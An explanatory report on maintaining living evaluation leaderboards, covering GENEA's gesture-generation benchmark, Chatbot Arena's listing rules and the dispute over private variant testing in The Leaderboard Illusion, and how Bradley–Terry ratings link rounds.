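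Paying customers still have an advantage that these replies don't address. They get detailed information about how Arena's visitors react to their models, and those visitors' votes decide the public ranking. A developer could use that information to suit a model to the visitors' tastes and move up the leaderboard, even if Arena treated every vote alike. Free entry doesn't remove this advantage over competitors who can't afford the analysis. *The Leaderboard Illusion* goes further and accuses Arena of treating developers unequally in private testing and access to data.

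Academic maintainers have no paying customers, but they have their own interests. GENEA's organisers have developed several gesture models, including Gesticulator, StyleGestures and AQ-GT, and some of them work for companies that use or sell animation. They have not yet ranked any of the models they list as their own, but if they do, they will be judging their own work against competitors' work. GENEA also invites entrants to co-author its reports, so some of the people interpreting the results entered systems themselves.

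However, GENEA's results are easier to check than Arena's. With the published motion and scripts, another research group could repeat the first two GENEA studies for about £3,400 in participants' pay. To repeat Arena's evaluation, the group would have to attract a similar crowd of visitors who bring their own questions.

### When maintenance lapses

Some leaderboards fail because nobody has time to update them. This happened to BEIR, a collection of 18 datasets for testing search software, even though a program scores the results and no human judges are needed. Its creators kept the first leaderboard in a public, read-only spreadsheet and entered by hand the results that researchers sent them. Kamalloo, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Resources for Brewing BEIR*, report that this worked while few people used the benchmark. As BEIR became popular, the correspondence took too much time and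 the spreadsheet went out of date.

Researchers went back to publishing their own tables, with competitors' scores copied from earlier papers. Many reported results on only 11 to 15 of the 18 datasets, and not always the same ones. That can distort a comparison badly, because some datasets are much harder than others. In tests by Kamalloo and colleagues, BM25, an older search method that matches words, averages 0.429 on all 18 datasets. Without the three on which it does worst, its average would be 0.474, the same as the best of their five models scored on the full set.

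Kamalloo and colleagues replaced the spreadsheet with a website where developers upload their results, at most once a day, and a program checks and scores them. They also invited researchers to add results they had already published. A leaderboard with human judges can't do this as easily, because each upload would require a new study that someone has to pay for.

Lack of money can also end a leaderboard, as happened to Yupp, a company with much the same business as Arena. Yupp opened to the public in June 2025 and gave people free access to more than 500 models. Users earned credits for saying which answers they preferred, and Yupp hoped to sell this data to AI developers. It attracted 1.3 million users and found a few developers willing to pay.

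Yupp announced on 31 March 2026 that it was closing. Telecomlive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* cites a post by Yupp's founder, Pankaj Gupta, who said the company had not achieved a strong product-market fit, meaning that too few customers wanted what it sold. According to techx24 (2026), the founders partly blamed the rapid improvement of AI models, and AI developers now tend to pay specialists, such as people with PhDs, for feedback. This may be a problem for any leaderboard funded by selling the opinions of ordinary users, though Arena reported its $100 million only three months later.

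Yupp kept its website open until 15 April so that users could read their old chats and download their data. Without new votes, its leaderboard could not rank any model released afterwards.

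## Rolling submissions: who may enter and how entries are checked

With rolling submissions, maintainers must decide which systems to accept, when to test them and how much to trust their developers' claims.

### Deadlines and queues

For entrants, a queue is mostly an improvement, because they can finish a system and publish it wherever they like before entering it.

The maintainers of a living benchmark have a harder job than the organisers of a challenge, who recruit participants once for a known list of systems. Because submissions arrive over time, the maintainers must choose between running a study for each new system and waiting for several. According to its website, GENEA expects its rating method to allow a separate evaluation of each submission, but also plans to begin its studies "once we have received enough submissions". Batching saves work and allows direct comparisons between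 the new systems, but the first team in a batch has to wait for the others.

In their 2024 proposal, Nagy and colleagues expected to return results one to two weeks after receiving a team's motion, once they had automated enough of the process. The promised turnaround on the website is two to four weeks, including up to one week for screening. An entry that arrives in a quiet period could take longer if the maintainers wait for a batch.

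A challenge can return results as quickly as a rolling queue once its deadline has passed. Yoon (2026), in *[CFP] GENEA Challenge @ ECCV 2026*, set a deadline of 28 June for motion submissions and promised results on 10 July, twelve days later. The main advantage of a queue is that teams don't have to wait for the next challenge. The previous GENEA Challenge was in 2023, so a team that just missed it had to wait almost three years.

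Rolling entry has barely started at GENEA. The leaderboard's planned launch slipped from March to June 2025, and in November 2025 GENEA still called it "upcoming". The maintainers invited the first six teams themselves and have added only one model since, Seamless, so there is little evidence yet about how well the queue works.

The organisers have made their challenge more like the leaderboard. The 2026 edition is open to published systems, whose teams need only send a one-page description of what they changed. Teams with new systems can submit a four-page report and publish the full paper at another conference. The organisers also plan to put the entries on the living leaderboard, in a new ranking for a different dataset. A challenge can therefore supply a leaderboard with a batch of systems. Complaints about rushed models and compulsory publication also apply less to the challenge than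 they did in 2023.

Open entry can attract more systems than people could affordably judge. SWE-bench, which tests whether AI systems can fix real software faults, accepts results at any time and checks the fixes automatically. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on one of its leaderboards, SWE-bench Verified, about thirteen months after its release. Across that leaderboard and a second one, half of the 212 entries came from companies. If GENEA received 133 gesture models, its test of how well gestures fit speech would alone cost about £30,000 in participants' pay, at the rate of its first results. Gesture generation is a much smaller field, so GENEA is unlikely to receive that many entries soon, but it has already prepared ways to turn entries away.

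A team first emails the maintainers, before starting any work. It names its model, links to a paper or other description, outlines the changes it plans and lists its members. The maintainers reply within a few days to say whether they can commit to an evaluation, so that the team does not retrain a model that won't be evaluated.

GENEA's maintainers give priority to established systems and may refuse those without earlier evaluation results. Requiring earlier results is a weak test of quality, because the maintainers' own survey found that such results are often unreliable. But having them shows that a team has developed its system far enough to study it.

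### Whether the outputs come from the described system

GENEA receives files of motion data, not the models that produced them. The maintainers can check whether the movement has the right format and looks plausible, but not how the team produced it. Someone could have corrected the worst moments by hand, and the maintainers might not be able to tell from the files.

GENEA therefore requires a technical report on the system's data, architecture, training and generation process. A team that enters a published system need only describe the adaptation. DiffuseStyleGesture's team, for example, disclosed that it had trained on only eleven of the BEAT2 speakers, all professional actors, and had adjusted the generated motion afterwards to make the body steadier. ConvoFusion's team had replaced the component that encodes speech. Nagy and colleagues published these details with the results, so readers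 can judge how far a rating applies to the system in the original paper. But readers can't learn from a report about a change that the team left out, so GENEA relies on teams to disclose their changes honestly.

Organisers can check that a model produces the submitted outputs by running it themselves. The REACT challenge (2026), on computer-generated facial reactions, asks teams to submit their trained models for evaluation, so its organisers can make this check and could also try the models on new inputs. However, they have to get every team's software working, and a company may not want to hand over its model.

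Arena sends each visitor's prompt to the developer's system, so it doesn't need to hold the models itself. The reply comes back during the conversation, so nobody has time to improve it by hand, but the developer still controls which model answers.

GENEA could copy another safeguard from automatically scored benchmarks. MERA Multi, described in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues, 2025), tests how well AI models handle Russian-language tasks with images, audio and video. Developers run the benchmark's code on their own computers and upload the resulting files. They then receive a score, which stays private unless they ask to publish it. If they do, experts check whether the result is reproducible, using information from the developer and log files written by the evaluation script.

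A log made during the run is better evidence than a description written afterwards, although an entrant could still alter it. Gesture teams could provide logs that include each sample's random seed, which fixes the model's random choices. Anyone with access to the model could then try to regenerate the same files.

### Hand-picked outputs

A team can make a system look better than it is by generating many versions of a movement and submitting the best, or by polishing the few seconds that participants will see. GENEA guards against this by choosing at random among five samples, having the maintainers select the clips, and keeping the clip times secret.

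The random choice doesn't stop a team from generating a hundred versions and sending the best five. This is harder with long recordings, because a version that starts well may get worse later. But several models build a long movement from ten-second pieces, and their teams could choose the best continuation at each step. The ratings would then partly reflect the taste of whoever made the choices. If a team used a program to choose instead, it could reasonably count the program as part of the system, provided the report mentioned it.

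DiffuseStyleGesture's five samples were nearly identical, so the random draw hardly mattered. Their diversity score was 0.001, compared with 0.011 to 0.020 for the other five models.

Keeping the clip times private protects the benchmark for one round at most. AMUSE's team sent only the segments that participants would see, so it must have known the times in advance. More importantly, GENEA publishes the videos from its studies, the BEAT2 test recordings are public, and the maintainers intend to use the same 108 segments in every study on BEAT2. A later entrant can therefore work out the times by matching the videos to the recordings, though there is no sign that anyone has done so. Using new clips in each round would restore the protection but make results somewhat harder to compare between rounds.

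A challenge can limit how long teams have to work with the test inputs. In the 2026 GENEA Challenge, teams were to receive the inputs on 21 June and submit their motion a week later. On the leaderboard, teams can work with the BEAT2 test inputs for as long as they like.

Teams can also enter many versions of a system and use the scores to learn which does best on the particular items in the test set. MultiMediate, a challenge on analysing people's behaviour in conversation, limits how often a team can have its results scored on the test set. MultiMediate's *Updates on test set evaluations* (2026) raised the limit to 20 for each task and ruled out any further increase. The organisers had also discovered that a wrong setting let teams mark their results as private, and they decided to publish those results so that teams could be compared. Developers who submit to MERA Multi, by contrast, can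 keep a bad score private.

GENEA's rules don't limit the number of attempts. Still, 20 attempts by one team are unlikely, because human judging is expensive and the maintainers can decline to evaluate another version.

### Training data

GENEA bans teams from training on the BEAT2 test recordings and on the corresponding files in BEAT, the earlier dataset from which BEAT2 was made. Without the second restriction, a team could train on the test material by downloading BEAT.

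The maintainers have to trust entrants about training data even more than about the origin of the outputs. The technical report describes the data, but the submitted motion may contain no trace of a violation. If a model had memorised the test recordings, its gestures might closely copy those of the real speakers, which the maintainers could look for. They would have little chance of spotting a company that had trained on its own private recordings, which the rules also forbid. To investigate, another group would need to retrain the model on the declared data, and a worse result could just mean that this group had trained it badly.

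Allowing any public dataset doesn't give every team equal training data. BEAT2 contains 60 hours of recordings. The Seamless Interaction dataset, which Meta used to train its Seamless model, contains 4,000 hours, according to Interactive Social Avatars, the workshop that hosts the 2026 challenge. Meta has released the dataset, but other teams need enough computing power to use it.

Arena's listing rules don't restrict training data. Visitors write their own prompts, so Arena has no fixed test set to protect. A bigger concern is whether the model visitors judged is the one people can later use.

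### Arena's listing rules

A developer can qualify for Arena's leaderboard by publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, or by offering the model through a public service or an API, which lets other people's software use it. In April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) required only that models be generally available to the public. By October, Arena had narrowed this to "first-party foundation models" with worldwide access, apparently to exclude products built on another company's model.

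A fourth route lets a developer launch a model on Arena first, where visitors can chat with it directly, and release it elsewhere shortly afterwards. The table lists the main rules as of October 2026.

| Applies to | Arena's rule | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Every listed model | At least 1,000 votes and a stable rating | Arena waits before listing it |
| Public models under test | The developer can't pause or stop the test | Arena publishes the score regardless |
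| Models with votes from before their release | Enough new votes after release | The score stays preliminary |
| Models launched early on Arena | A public promise of release within two weeks of the score | Arena removes a late model |
| Models launched early on Arena | Written confirmation that the tested model is the one the developer intends to release | Arena removes a model that turns out to differ |
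| Launched models | At least 30 days of access | Arena removes the model |

A thousand votes place a model only roughly. Against equally good opponents, its win rate would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points in either direction, or roughly 20 points on Arena's rating scale. Arena says it usually collects more votes than that. It doesn't specify how many new votes are "enough" to turn a preliminary score into an ordinary one, so a reader can't tell from the rules how much an ordinary score still depends on earlier votes.

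If a public model is doing badly, the ban on stopping a test prevents its developer from withdrawing it before the score is published. The ban doesn't apply to unreleased models, which developers can test anonymously and withdraw. Arena's critics object to this exception.

Between April and October, Arena also removed a sentence from its rules that had allowed developers to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. These can change a model's tone and the length of its answers, so visitors might have judged behaviour that ordinary users wouldn't get. The newer rules don't specify whether developers may still choose the system prompt.

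### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick showed why these rules were necessary in April 2025. The version on the Arena leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the model Meta had released for download. Meta had customised it to appeal to human judges, so its Arena score was a poor guide to the released model.

After questions from the public, LMArena (Arena's name at the time) issued a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 8 April. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could read the answers and see how visitors had voted. It also added the downloadable version to the site and promised results for it shortly. LMArena wrote that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. It said it was changing its own rules to prevent further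 confusion.

Readers could guess from the word "Experimental" in the name that the models might differ, but not how. LMArena's statement suggests that the rules were open to interpretation. Public scrutiny after the release was the safeguard that worked, and it was possible because anyone could download the other version and compare its answers.

Under the current rules for early launches, Meta would have had to confirm in writing that the two versions were identical. That statement would have been false, and Meta could no longer have blamed a misunderstanding. Once the difference was discovered, Arena would also have removed the model until visitors had judged the public version.

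The rules still rely partly on the developer's word. The written confirmation concerns the model a company intends to release, and companies can change their plans. A developer could also give Arena one version and its customers another. This is harder to detect when the weights are secret, because outsiders can reach the model only through the developer's own service. Differences in style might reveal it, but models vary their answers anyway, so small changes would be difficult to prove. New votes after release help only if Arena collects them from the version customers use.

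The rules also do not forbid a developer from customising a model to please Arena's visitors. Meta could have kept its place on the leaderboard by releasing the experimental version. The fourth check ensures that a rating belongs to a real product, but it does not test whether pleasing visitors makes that product better for other purposes.

### Excluding the bottom half

GENEA's maintainers have also considered excluding weak systems. In 2024, Nagy and colleagues proposed refusing any model that would "clearly be in the bottom half of the rankings". They would allow exceptions for unusual features, such as generating gestures in real time or learning from very little data. Screening would begin with automatic metrics, including the Fréchet Gesture Distance and a measure of jerkiness. The maintainers would then look at the motion themselves and perhaps run a small user study.

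The website now describes a milder policy. GENEA may refuse systems that are "clearly far below the state-of-the-art" and expects to reject submitted motion only in exceptional cases, such as when a character jerks violently or barely moves.

The main reason to screen entries is to save money. Each refusal saves about £230 in pay on the speech study, plus the cost of the realism comparisons. But the worst systems already cost little to rank in the realism study, because the maintainers stop collecting comparisons for them early, as they did for AMUSE and DiffuseStyleGesture. Refusing these systems therefore saves less than the average cost per model.

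However, the same proposal describes the metrics as poorly validated. The first results suggest how they would have performed. DiffuseStyleGesture had a Fréchet Gesture Distance of 7.11, where lower is better, while the other five models scored between 0.47 and 0.79, so any sensible cut-off would have flagged it first. That warning would have been correct for realism. But in the updated results by Nagy and colleagues, DiffuseStyleGesture has the highest score for fit to speech among the original six models, at 60.9 per cent, just ahead of HoloGest at 60.0 per cent.

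If the maintainers had relied on this metric, they would have excluded one of the two best models at matching speech and lost the clearest evidence that realism and fit to speech are separate abilities. They might also have excluded the model after watching its motion, since the faults were visible and a silent video doesn't show how well motion fits speech.

Even with perfect predictions, "the bottom half" is ambiguous on a leaderboard with two rankings. Of the original six models, only HoloGest was in the top half of both, and only AMUSE was in the bottom half of both. The maintainers would have to say whether a system must be in the top half of both rankings or just one. The threshold would also rise over time, because refusing weak systems would make the field stronger.

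Screening for obvious technical failures is easier to defend, because maintainers don't need a human study to establish that a frozen character isn't gesturing. In less obvious cases, they can't tell whether they were wrong to reject a system, because it never receives the human judgments that might show it deserved a place. They could estimate the error rate by admitting a few rejected systems at random, but this would use up some of the money that screening saves.

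## Private testing and selective reporting: the dispute over Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting means testing several versions of a system and publishing only the best result. Arena's rules make this possible, because developers see the ratings of their unreleased models privately and can withdraw any they don't want. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies had used these rules to climb the rankings. Arena, then called LMArena, disputed much of the paper but changed some of its rules.

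### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants of a model. Each rating is based on a limited number of votes, so by chance some will be too high and others too low. If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 ratings will exceed the variants' true rating by about two standard errors on average.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the standard error of an Arena rating at about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, for a model facing equally good opponents. With 3,000 votes per variant, the standard error is 6.3 points, so the best rating among 27 variants would be about 13 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, it would be about 22 points too high. Increasing the number of variants from 27 to 50 would add less than two points at 3,000 votes each.

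Visitors continue to vote on the winning variant after the developer releases it. The new votes are as likely to understate its strength as to overstate it, so they dilute the original excess in its score. The table assumes that the developer chose from 27 equally strong variants with 3,000 votes each, and that the maintainers weight old and new votes equally.

| Fresh votes after release | Average excess, old and new votes pooled | Standard error if only fresh votes count |
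|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 points | – |
| 2,000 | 8 points | 7.8 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 6.3 points |
| 9,000 | 3 points | 3.7 points |
| 27,000 | 1 point | 2.1 points |

If the maintainers discard the 3,000 old votes, the excess disappears at once, however many variants the developer tried. The new rating can still be wrong, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. It is also less precise because it is based on fewer votes.

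The calculation changes when the variants differ in quality. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the developer tests 50 of them, again with 3,000 votes each, the best observed rating will be about 47 points above the average variant. About 43 of those points are real, because the developer has mostly picked a variant that voters prefer. Only about 4 are luck, which fresh votes would remove. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 56 points, using an approximation that overestimates the gap, and counts all 56 as bias.

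LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes the same distinction and argues that helping to select the best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a good argument for someone choosing a chatbot, since voters do prefer the released model, but a weaker one for someone comparing two companies when one had 50 attempts and the other had one. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a company whose models were slightly weaker on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several and publishing the best.

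### Meta's 27 variants

The researchers combined several sources covering about two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers. Most of the battles came from data that LMArena released. That data left out private tests, so between January and March 2025 the researchers also ran a script that collected 5,864 battles from the site, about 150 a day. The script asked each anonymous model who it was and who had trained it. LMArena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have affected the ratings.

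The researchers used the answers to attribute 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for questions about images. They found none from academic laboratories.

Models can be wrong about their own identity, and some of LMArena's own experimental systems answered that they were ChatGPT. Four of the 27 attributions to Meta are based on only one or two replies, but most of the others are based on ten or more, and LMArena did not challenge the count in its response. In the version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the abstract no longer names Meta and refers instead to one provider that tested 27 variants before one of its models appeared in second place.

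The researchers never saw the private variants' ratings, so they could not measure how much Meta gained. Instead, they ran an experiment with models from Cohere, the AI company whose research arm led the study. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. The copies got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

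LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the experiment gave no evidence of a real difference. That is correct, but the researchers' argument doesn't depend on a real difference. With margins of about 20 points either way, chance can easily produce a 17-point gap between identical models, and a developer who is free to publish just one result will publish the higher score of 1,069.

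### How large the effect is

The paper's most widely repeated number, a gain of about 100 points, came from a simulation. LMArena objected that the researchers had drawn the ratings from a bell curve whose width they had chosen. A wider curve gives a larger gain, so the result depended on that choice and not on data from the site. The paper also reports the gain inconsistently, giving about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary of its findings and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. Neither number is a reliable estimate of what any company gained.

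The two sides hardly disagree about the gain from testing identical variants. LMArena's simulation, with 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, produced a gain of about 11 points. An appendix to the paper gives 17.7 points for the same case, and an exact calculation using a normal distribution gives about 14. A model with an 11-point lead would be expected to win fewer than 52 battles in 100, so the lead is weak evidence of a difference in quality, but a gain of that size can change the order of models with nearly equal scores.

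LMArena added that the gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. This is correct for gains due to luck, but how quickly they shrink depends on how many old votes remain in the calculation. The claim also doesn't cover gains a developer makes by picking the variant that best suits Arena's visitors.

LMArena openly defended that kind of selection. According to The Decoder, it considered it a good thing if testing helps developers optimise for millions of people's preferences. The Decoder also reported that Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, had doubts about the rankings. He had been disappointed by a top-ranked Gemini model when he used it himself, and had found a much lower-ranked Claude model among the best. His experience alone can't establish whether the votes favour the right qualities.

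### Whether every developer had the same chance

The researchers called private testing of many variants an "unstated policy" that favoured a few companies. LMArena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It added that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for OpenAI or xAI.

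The text of the old policy partly supports each side. LMSYS (2024) described anonymous testing, private results and the right to withdraw, so none of these was secret, but it did not mention testing several variants at once. The researchers say they learned of the practice only in discussions that began in November 2024, after they asked LMArena why one of Cohere's models appeared so rarely. Cohere's private tests came later, as part of the study. If developers have to ask to discover an option, it isn't equally available to everyone, even if the maintainers would have granted every request.

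By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed all developers to test multiple variants before release. This settled the complaint about secrecy, but it also made the practice official.

### Who receives the votes and prompts

Private testing also lets developers collect the prompts that Arena sends to their servers. Under the rules at the time, developers whose models ran elsewhere could request a fifth of the data on their models. Cohere raised its share of the prompts from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent by entering three variants instead of one.

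Some models also appeared in battles far more often than others. On their busiest days in the researchers' sample, one model from Google and one from OpenAI each appeared in 34 per cent of battles, while no model from the small company Reka exceeded 3.3 per cent. These figures exaggerate the contrast, partly because OpenAI's comes from only 100 battles, collected the day after the date in the model's name, when it was new. Choosing each company's highest day also inflates the figures, just as choosing the best of 27 ratings inflates a score, especially for companies with many models. LMArena said that it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable.

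The totals over many months are better evidence. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of all the data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had together received 29.7 per cent.

LMArena said the paper put the share of open models at 8.8 per cent when the true share was 40.9 per cent. This dispute is mostly about definitions. The paper's figure of 8.9 per cent covers only models with permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0, which it calls open-source. Adding the models it calls open-weight brings the share to 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure.

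To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model that differed only in their share of Arena training data, which was 0, 30 or 70 per cent. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent. The win rate was 23.5 per cent without Arena data, 42.7 per cent with the 30 per cent share and 49.9 per cent with the 70 per cent share. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the copies scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 per cent, in the same order.

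LMArena replied that ArenaHard is not Arena, since its prompts never change and no people vote. The objection is fair, so the doubled win rate shouldn't be read as a prediction about the leaderboard. The experiment is still good evidence that Arena data helps a model answer prompts like Arena's. The researchers' further claim, that the gain was specific to Arena, has weaker support because MMLU doesn't test open-ended answers. The models might have improved at conversation in general without scoring higher on MMLU.

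New prompts offer less protection than they seem to, because visitors often repeat earlier ones. Among the prompts Cohere received from Arena, 7.3 per cent of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. A developer with a large sample from one month therefore already has part of the next month's test. The maintainers tightened their limit on copies of the most common prompts in July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. This filter removes about 10 per cent of all votes.

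### How retirement can distort a ranking

The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles by spring 2025, although LMArena listed only 47 as retired. The 205 included 80 per cent of proprietary models and 88 or 89 per cent of open ones. That gap is modest, but because the removals were unannounced, it was hard for anyone to check how LMArena chose which models to remove.

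Retiring models can also affect those that stay. The researchers simulated four models, A to D, on two kinds of task. On the first kind, D lost 90 per cent of its battles against B and 70 per cent against C. On the second, it beat B 80 per cent of the time and C 90 per cent. Most battles in the first half used the first kind of task, and most in the second half used the second.

When D took part throughout, B and C beat it early and lost to it later. When D was removed halfway, B and C kept their early wins and avoided the later losses, so they ranked too high. D ranked too low because its rating mainly reflected the task it was bad at. A also ranked too low because it would have beaten D even more often on the second task.

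The researchers chose win rates that reverse sharply, so the simulation shows that an error is possible but not how large it is on Arena. Visitors' prompts did change, though, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9 per cent in April 2023 to 43.5 per cent in January 2025. A multilingual model that was retired early would have missed many of the prompts that suited it. In a second simulation, with seven models, restricting which pairs could be compared was enough to rank the four weakest incorrectly.

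LMArena's reply did not address either simulation. In July 2025 the maintainers began giving common kinds of battle less weight and rare ones more, partly to compensate for retired models. Arena now says this reweighting keeps ratings unbiased no matter how often it shows each model. Reweighting can correct for unequal numbers of battles but can't supply the votes a retired model would have received on newer prompts.

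### What changed by late 2026

The paper ended with five recommendations. The table compares them with Arena's policy as of October 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested, with no withdrawals | Scores of unreleased models stay private, and developers may withdraw them | Not adopted |
| Cap private variants, for example at three at a time | Developers may test several, within the system's capacity | No cap |
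| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire models and gives examples of reasons | Not adopted |
| Choose the pairs whose votes would reduce uncertainty most | Public models appear about equally often, with adjustments | Partly met |
| List every retired model | A public list, which began in June 2025 | Adopted |

The label for preliminary scores is the change that bears most directly on selective reporting. In its reply, LMArena had promised to mark a score as "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label it introduced in September 2025 applies more broadly, to every model tested anonymously before its release, but has no fixed vote threshold.

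Some of the excess would have remained even at the promised threshold. LMArena used to publish scores after 2,000 votes, when the best of 27 equally strong variants would score about 16 points too high. The label, which warns readers about the excess but does not correct it, would come off after 2,000 more votes, when the score would still be about 8 points too high.

Arena could correct it by discarding the early votes, and it has shown that this is practical. On 12 July 2026, it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in the changelog entry. The model had been on those leaderboards since June, so the change may have had nothing to do with private testing.

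Arena also still shares conversations from private tests to help developers improve their models, and its policy no longer contains the limit of 20 per cent of votes that LMSYS stated in 2024. Arena reserves only a fifth of battles for public models, so up to four-fifths could include an unreleased model.

The main remaining criticism is that readers can't see how many variants a developer tested before publishing a score. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, asked for a footnote giving that number and the scores of the variants the developer didn't release. The October 2026 policy doesn't require this footnote, which would let developers keep testing privately before a launch while giving readers a way to judge the result afterwards.

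Even with full disclosure, a similar bias would remain at the top of the public table, because readers themselves pick the highest of many scores. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 conference paper, measures the problem on simulated data modelled on an automatically scored leaderboard. The model in first place was truly the best at most 58 per cent of the time, depending on the task. To be 95 per cent sure of including the best one, a reader would have had to consider between 8 and 35 models. A simulation of Chatbot Arena showed the same instability.

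## Putting the results of different rounds on one scale

A gesture model that wins 60 per cent of its comparisons in March may be no better than one that wins 55 per cent in September, because the first may have faced weaker opponents. Nagy and colleagues described this problem in their 2024 proposal. Some pairs of systems get far more votes than others, and a new study may share neither systems nor clips with an earlier one. Like Arena, they chose the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength.

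### From votes to ratings

In the Bradley–Terry model every system has one number, its rating, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two ratings. If system A leads system B by d points, the probability that a judge prefers A is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a 200-point lead, the exponent is −0.5. Ten to the power of −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is 0.76, so A should win 76 per cent of the time. A 10-point lead corresponds to 51 per cent, a 100-point lead to 64 per cent and a 400-point lead to 91 per cent. The base of 10 and the divisor of 400 are conventions from chess. Other values would stretch or shrink the scale without changing the predictions.

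A program chooses the ratings that make the observed votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If A beat B in 76 of 100 votes, a gap of 200 points makes that result most probable. With many systems, the program adjusts all the ratings together until each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A system that wins 60 of 100 votes against strong opponents therefore gets a higher rating than one that wins 60 of 100 against weak opponents.

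Chess organisations traditionally use a different procedure, Elo, which adjusts two players' ratings a little after each game, so the final ratings depend on the order of the games. Arena began with Elo and later switched to fitting all votes at once. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that Elo-style updates never converge to the true ratings, whereas the joint fit does, provided true ratings exist. Continual updating suits chess players, who improve and decline, better than models that stay fixed after release.

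### Linking two systems that never met

Maintainers can link the results of two rounds by including the same system, called an anchor, in both. Suppose system K is the anchor. In the first round, judges prefer system A to K in 64 of 100 votes. In the second round, A is absent and judges prefer a new system, B, to K in 76 of 100 votes. A is then 100 points above K and B is 200 points above K. B therefore leads A by 100 points and should win 64 per cent of votes against it, although no judge has compared the two.

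The link is less precise than a direct comparison, because the errors of both rounds add up. In this example, the margin of error on B's lead is about 107 points either way, so A could be slightly better. If the maintainers had used the same 200 votes to compare A with B directly, the margin would have been about 50 points.

A good anchor is also close in quality to the systems it links. If K loses 98 of 100 votes, its estimated deficit is 676 points, and if it loses 99, the deficit is 798. That single vote moves the estimate by more than 120 points, compared with about 7 points when two systems are evenly matched.

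GENEA's most useful anchor is motion capture, because the recordings never change and the leading models are close to them in realism. For a weak model such as DiffuseStyleGesture, a comparison with AMUSE is more informative. Any system that people judge in more than one round can serve as an anchor. Arena has many of these because people keep comparing its older models with new ones. According to Arena's changelog, retired models' past battles still count in the fit, since they contain information about the models that remain.

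### Why every older GENEA rating fell

When GENEA added Seamless and about 4,000 votes in 2026, every earlier system's rating fell. The table compares the realism ratings by Nagy and colleagues before and after this update. The last column applies a rule from Arena, explained below, to GENEA's intervals.

| System | 2025 rating | 2026 rating | Change | 95% interval, 2026 | Possible ranks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
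| Motion capture | 1133 | 1118 | −15 | 1100–1136 | 1–2 |
| Seamless | – | 1112 | – | 1094–1130 | 1–3 |
| ConvoFusion | 1102 | 1084 | −18 | 1071–1097 | 2–5 |
| RAG-Gesture | 1088 | 1066 | −22 | 1052–1080 | 3–6 |
| HoloGest | 1084 | 1064 | −20 | 1049–1078 | 3–6 |
| Semantic Gesticulator | 1070 | 1056 | −14 | 1042–1070 | 4–6 |
| AMUSE | 824 | 818 | −6 | 785–849 | 7 |
| DiffuseStyleGesture | 701 | 684 | −17 | 641–723 | 8 |

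The Bradley–Terry model predicts votes from the differences between ratings, so adding 50 points to every rating would change none of its predictions, and the maintainers have to set the overall level by some convention. GENEA's ratings average 1,000 in both years, which suggests that its software holds the average constant. Seamless entered 112 points above that average, so the ratings of the other seven systems had to fall by 16 points on average, even though their gestures had not become worse.

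The gap between motion capture and ConvoFusion grew only from 31 points to 34, which lowered ConvoFusion's expected win rate against motion capture from 45.6 to 45.1 per cent. Some gaps changed more, such as RAG-Gesture's lead over AMUSE, which shrank from 264 points to 248. But AMUSE's interval is 64 points wide, so a change of that size is not surprising.

A reader who compared ConvoFusion's 1084 with its earlier 1102 would wrongly conclude that it had declined. Comparing a GENEA rating with an Arena rating is equally meaningless, because no votes connect the two leaderboards. The maintainers could avoid some confusion by fixing motion capture's rating at, say, 1,000. ConvoFusion would then have gone from 969 to 966. But any error in the estimate for motion capture would shift every other system's published rating.

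### How certain a rating or a rank is

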